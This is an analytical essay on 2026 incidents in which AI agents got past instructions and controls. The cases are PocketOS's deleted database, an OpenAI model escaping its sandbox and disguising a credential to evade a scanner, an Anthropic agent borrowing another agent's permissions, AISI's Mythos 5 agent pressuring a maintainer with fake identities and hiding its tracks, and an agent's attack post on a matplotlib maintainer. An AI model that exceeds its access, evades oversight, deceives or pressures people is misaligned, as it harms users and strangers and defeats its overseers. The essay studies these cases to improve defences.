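PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. About 30 hours later, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

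The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses on Railway, which hosted its systems.

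The agent used this token to delete the volume with a single request to Railway's programming interface (API), which required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the production database and its backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the rest of Crane's account, though a model's later explanation isn't a record of how it made a choice.

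The newest backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. On the Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, but its dashboard had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Crane's post therefore describes the disruption better than the final damage.

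Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has now given the API the same 48-hour undo period and delayed the deletion of backups too. Like a delay before deployment, this makes a mistake much less damaging, though it doesn't make an agent tool-like.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens had no useful limits, and that one made for web addresses could delete anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or a single environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token produced one for the whole account.

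Railway's narrower tokens would have helped only partly. A token limited to staging should have stopped the agent from deleting a production volume. But PocketOS managed the web addresses of its live services with the token the agent used, so that token needed access to production. Abdelwahab describes project tokens as limited by environment, not by type of action, so a production token might still have allowed the deletion. Crane's demand for tokens that are also limited by action is reasonable.

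Requiring a human to approve merges would not have helped here, because the agent could delete the database without merging anything. A confirmation that only a person could complete, such as one sent to Crane's phone, would probably have stopped the deletion. Crane wants every provider to require such a confirmation for destructive actions.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents instead. The user chooses which projects it covers, the tokens expire quickly, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. He claims that with these limits "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", which is too strong because they apply only while an agent uses that connection. An agent that finds an old token on the same laptop can bypass them, much as the one at PocketOS did.

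At both Replit and PocketOS, the user believed that the agent was working away from production, but the label "development" or "staging" did not stop a command from reaching live data. To check whether an agent is separated from production, a team has to find out which credentials it could use, including those in forgotten files, because the branch settings don't show them.

### Amazon's disputed review rules

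In March 2026, Amazon's retail business held a meeting about recent outages of its website and app. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. One recent outage had lasted nearly six hours and stopped customers from completing purchases. Amazon attributed it to an erroneous software deployment.

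According to the same report, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Many outlets took this to mean that Amazon was putting people back in charge of its agents.

Amazon denied it, saying in a correction that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

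Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports this denial alongside internal documents that CNBC and the Financial Times obtained. Treadwell had written that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and the later one no longer included the reference to AI.

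Someone at Amazon apparently planned stricter controls, but it is unclear whether the senior approval rule ever took effect. Treadwell's sentence might describe a proposal that Amazon dropped or a practice that it doesn't consider new, so citing the rule as Amazon policy would be a mistake. The peer review for production access that followed the December outage is better established, because Amazon announced it. That review covers production access in general, not just AI-assisted changes.

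It's unclear whether a senior engineer's approval would have prevented the wiki incident. Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer changed code or acted on a live system, and only a code change would have gone through a merge. Even then, a colleague who trusted the same wiki might have approved the mistake. The engineer, rather than the AI tool, decided what to do, and the mistake still reached customers. Amazon also says its systems let the error spread further than it should have, and staged release can reduce that kind of spread.

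### Models that decide which releases need a person

Some teams may want to require approval only for risky releases, as Vercel does for risky merges. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for automating deployments, published a demonstration in which a model decides when to ask a person.

When a release is ready, Octopus gives Claude links to all the commits in it. Claude reads the commits and rates their combined impact from 1 to 10 in seven categories, including security, business logic, dependencies and documentation. If any high-risk category scores above 5, the release waits for a person's approval. Otherwise, Octopus deploys it without approval.

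Octopus Deploy tried this on two invented releases. The first, three commits adding gibberish to a text file, went out automatically. The second, which updated dependencies and the safety of web links, had to wait for a person. The deployment was simulated, and two clear-cut examples can't show how often the model would underrate a dangerous change. Vercel's model still missed some security changes after weeks of tuning.

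The scoring could go wrong on a change like the delivery fix, which alters one character. Claude might give it 3 for business logic because so little code changed, or 8 because it affects what customers pay. The prompt uses the word "impact" without defining it and doesn't describe what the application does. A team could improve the prompt by listing the rules that matter most to its customers and testing the scores on past changes that caused trouble.

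Scoring whole releases may also miss a risky change if an agent spreads it over several small releases that each score 5 or below. This could happen even if nobody intended to avoid the check. Someone could also plant instructions in a commit to lower the release's score, just as they could to influence an AI reviewer.

The gatekeeper needs its own credentials. Octopus advises giving a model a few narrow tools for outside services instead of a general one such as `curl`, which can send almost any web request. This is good advice, because the agent at PocketOS used `curl` to delete the database. But Octopus's demonstration also requires a GitHub token with the `repo` scope, which on a classic token allows writing to repositories as well as reading them. A model that only needs to read commits should have a read-only token.

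Whether skipping the release approval is acceptable depends on who has already reviewed the change. If a colleague has read and approved the delivery fix, a low score means one person decided on the change instead of two. If Claude wrote the fix and an AI reviewer approved it, a low score from Claude sends it to customers before any person has looked at it.

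## Written instructions compared with enforced limits

A developer could write "never merge your own pull requests" in the repository's AGENTS.md file, or give the agent an account without permission to merge. The agent may misread the written instruction, forget it or set it aside for another instruction. Withholding the permission is an enforced limit, so the account can't merge even if the agent tries.

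Instructions failed at Bashi AI, where a session told only to do research merged two pull requests, and at Replit, where an agent deleted a database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. Enforced limits can also fail, because they usually restrict one account, and an agent that lacks a permission can sometimes find someone else who has it.

### How much an instruction does

Claude Code supports both written instructions and enforced limits. A team can put standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic describes as context for the model, "not enforced configuration". The team can also set permission rules, and Anthropic says the program around the model enforces them. A rule that denies a whole tool hides it from Claude, while a narrower rule blocks particular commands when Claude attempts them.

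Written instructions can still matter a great deal. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, describes a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products. When the researchers removed one sentence about getting the user's consent, the share of tests in which Claude Code did more than the user had asked rose from 0% to 17.1%. Teams have good reason to include such a sentence, but a rate of 0% in one set of tests doesn't guarantee the same result with a different task or the next model. In the same study, switching the model within a single product changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points.

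Some limits rely partly on instructions and partly on enforcement. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask permission. If an agent must ask before running a command, the program enforces the pause, but what happens next depends on the judgement of a person or another model. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual starting mode in the terminal, a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

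A merge gate, the point where a person must approve or merge a change, is also only partly an enforced limit. The platform enforces the wait, and the rest depends on the reviewer's judgement.

### When an agent asks another agent

Suppose the shop has a support agent that reads complaints and posts in the team's chat, but has no access to code. Customers complain about paying for delivery on £50 orders. The support agent asks in the chat for a fix, and a coding agent that also reads the chat pushes one. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, but the support agent has changed the shop's code through the coding agent, which its permissions were meant to prevent.

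Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that responds to alerts by reading logs, looking for the cause and sometimes drafting a fix. It can only write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs, so it can't deploy anything. A fix has to go through a separate system that includes a human reviewer.

After a model upgrade, the agent, on its own initiative, contacted another Claude instance that could write code and asked it over Slack to push the fix. A human review gate caught this, as Anthropic had designed it to. Clinton gives no date for the episode and doesn't say whether the second agent had already written the change.

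The agent used a permission it already had, posting messages, in a way that Anthropic hadn't planned for. Clinton concludes that a company should limit an agent's access and actions, rather than rely on the model's instructions or on what the company believes the model can do. He adds that an agent's access includes the other agents it can reach.

That is good advice, but the incident agent has to post messages to do its job, and posting is also an action. If an engineer had read its message and then asked the coding agent for the fix, nobody would have objected. It is therefore probably better to limit whose requests the coding agent accepts. Copilot's cloud agent ignores comments from people without write access, and Anthropic's GitHub Action rejects other bots unless a team lists them. A coding agent on Slack could likewise accept requests only from people allowed to make the change themselves.

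Anthropic still lets its agents talk to one another, and Clinton says they now do so routinely on Slack. He advises other companies to keep such conversations in the channels that people use. Anthropic logs every message between agents and treats the agents as a possible insider threat, with alerts when they behave improperly. Logging makes it easier to trace an agent's use of borrowed permissions, but doesn't by itself prevent it.

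The outcome also depended on how critical the code was. Anthropic lets AI reviewers approve some changes, so an AI reviewer might approve a similar request about less critical code without any person seeing it.

### OpenAI's model and the public pull request

In a case at OpenAI, an instruction and an enforced limit both failed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI tried the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement.

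OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit a pull request on GitHub. OpenAI also ran the model in a sandbox that was supposed to block outside access. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then opened a pull request in the public repository. Earlier models had given up when blocked, which had made the sandbox look stronger than it was.

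OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the same contest. The leaked idea was a training technique, so the harm was small. But closing the pull request couldn't make the idea private again, and the same would have been true of a password or a customer list.

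In another incident, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the attempt contained a credential. The model then disguised the credential and said it was doing so to get around the scanner. OpenAI warns that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

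OpenAI then replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of these, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments, and failed. After this test, OpenAI restored limited internal access, still under monitoring. By 20 July, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

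In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the pause but warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. Replaying known failures can reveal little about unknown ones. OpenAI largely accepts this. It says no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it relies on monitoring and the ability to pause to handle what the tests miss. This is sensible if the monitor detects trouble in time. For the pull request, it would have had to act before other people read the page.

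### Pressure on a maintainer in a UK test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident a few days later. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it left internet access open and had the developers' misuse filters switched off.

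In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent needed a maintainer's approval, so it created fake identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

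AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had not told it not to. Such an instruction had seemed unnecessary because the models' developers had trained them to behave well. Playtech's report suggests that a one-sentence instruction might have helped, but OpenAI's experience suggests that it might not have been enough. Errors in some prompts had also led agents to believe that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. These errors can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed.

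AISI can't yet tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It found that no real-world harm resulted, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. It concludes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and is now building finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

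### The matplotlib pull request

In February 2026, outside any safety test, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act on its own through a computer. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue". The project reserved these simple tasks for people learning to contribute and required a human to be involved in any new code.

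Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name and linked to it from the pull request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

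The agent probably attacked him without being told to. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, open pull requests and write a blog. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

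The public record fits that account. Shambaugh found that the agent was active on GitHub at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and published the attack eight hours in. But there are no logs of what the operator told it during that time, and nobody can verify the operator's story. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. Those odds seem reasonable, but they are the target's own estimate.

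The agent did have written limits. A file describing its personality included the rule "Don't be an asshole", but also an instruction not to stand down when it was right. A model that reads both has to decide which applies. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added. Written instructions are an especially weak limit when the agent can rewrite them.

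Matplotlib's policy was also a written instruction. By June, its *Contributing guide* listed using agents to open pull requests or post comments as an unacceptable use of AI. An agent with an ordinary GitHub account can still do both. The project could enforce a limit by accepting pull requests only from people with write access, but that would shut out the newcomers for whom it writes introductory issues.

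### What the merge gate did not cover

The table sets the limits in these four cases beside what happened outside the merge.

| Case | Told limit | Enforced limit | What went ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's incident agent | None that Clinton mentions | No permission to deploy | A request to another agent |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Post results only to Slack | A sandbox, which had a weakness | A public pull request, whose idea others used |
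| AISI's test | None against targeting people | A maintainer had to approve | Fake identities and messages to real people |
| Matplotlib | The operator's rule about conduct; the project's policy | A maintainer had to merge | A public attack on the maintainer |

The merge gate worked in three of the four cases. In the fourth, OpenAI itself withdrew the pull request, so we learn little from the case about whether the contest's maintainers would have stopped a bad change.

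This supports the argument that a required approval keeps an agent a tool, since the code stayed out when a person refused it. But the argument covers only the running product. The messages, posts and requests took effect as soon as the agents sent them, and no person decided on them first, although matplotlib's agent may have had orders. The agents were not acting as tools in those steps, even where a person controlled every merge.

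Some of these actions also targeted the approval gate. The third premise, that the approval is a person's decision, would still have been true if AISI's agent had fooled the maintainer, because the maintainer would have made a real decision based on false evidence. Requiring two approvals helps only if the agent can't deceive both reviewers in the same way.

A team that worries about messages and posts therefore has to limit them separately. According to Clinton, Anthropic's developers work on remote machines where agents can reach only approved destinations. This gives an agent fewer ways to leak data or contact strangers, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent in the incident, because that agent was supposed to use Slack. Holding public posts as drafts until a person releases them would have given the operator in the matplotlib case a chance to read the attack and stop it.

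People may not review commands reliably when they face many permission prompts. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* reports an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 people using Claude Code. Each person saw a permission prompt for an obviously dangerous command at some point, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands.

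Anthropic has a commercial interest in the experiment's result because it sells auto mode. Merge review also differs from answering permission prompts, because maintainers usually see fewer requests, have more time for each one and have reason to distrust a stranger's code. Still, the experiment suggests that an approval step becomes less effective the more often people have to use it, which matters for teams whose agents open dozens of pull requests a day.

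These four published cases don't show how often agents behave like this. Companies, institutes and bloggers publish episodes because they are unusual, and they don't write reports about agents that simply follow instructions. AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 43 runs. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of those, or about 21% of all runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The agents also had open internet access and lacked filters, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 earlier test transcripts for similar behaviour, which may give a better idea of how common it was in AISI's own work.

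Laboratory studies measure how often agents break limits, but in situations that researchers designed to be difficult. Playtech describes a study that gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 2,208 deliberately vague requests to manage software systems. The agents broke at least one of the scenario's limits in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs. Clearer requests should lead to fewer violations, though the study can't show how many fewer.

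The selection also affects the successful cases. People could report that the gate held at Anthropic and in AISI's test because someone noticed the attempt. If an agent had persuaded a maintainer to merge malicious code that nobody later recognised, there would be no case to count, so three out of four is not a success rate for human review. A team could measure that rate by slipping harmful changes into its human reviewers' ordinary queue and counting how many get approved, as Clinton's team does with its AI reviewers.
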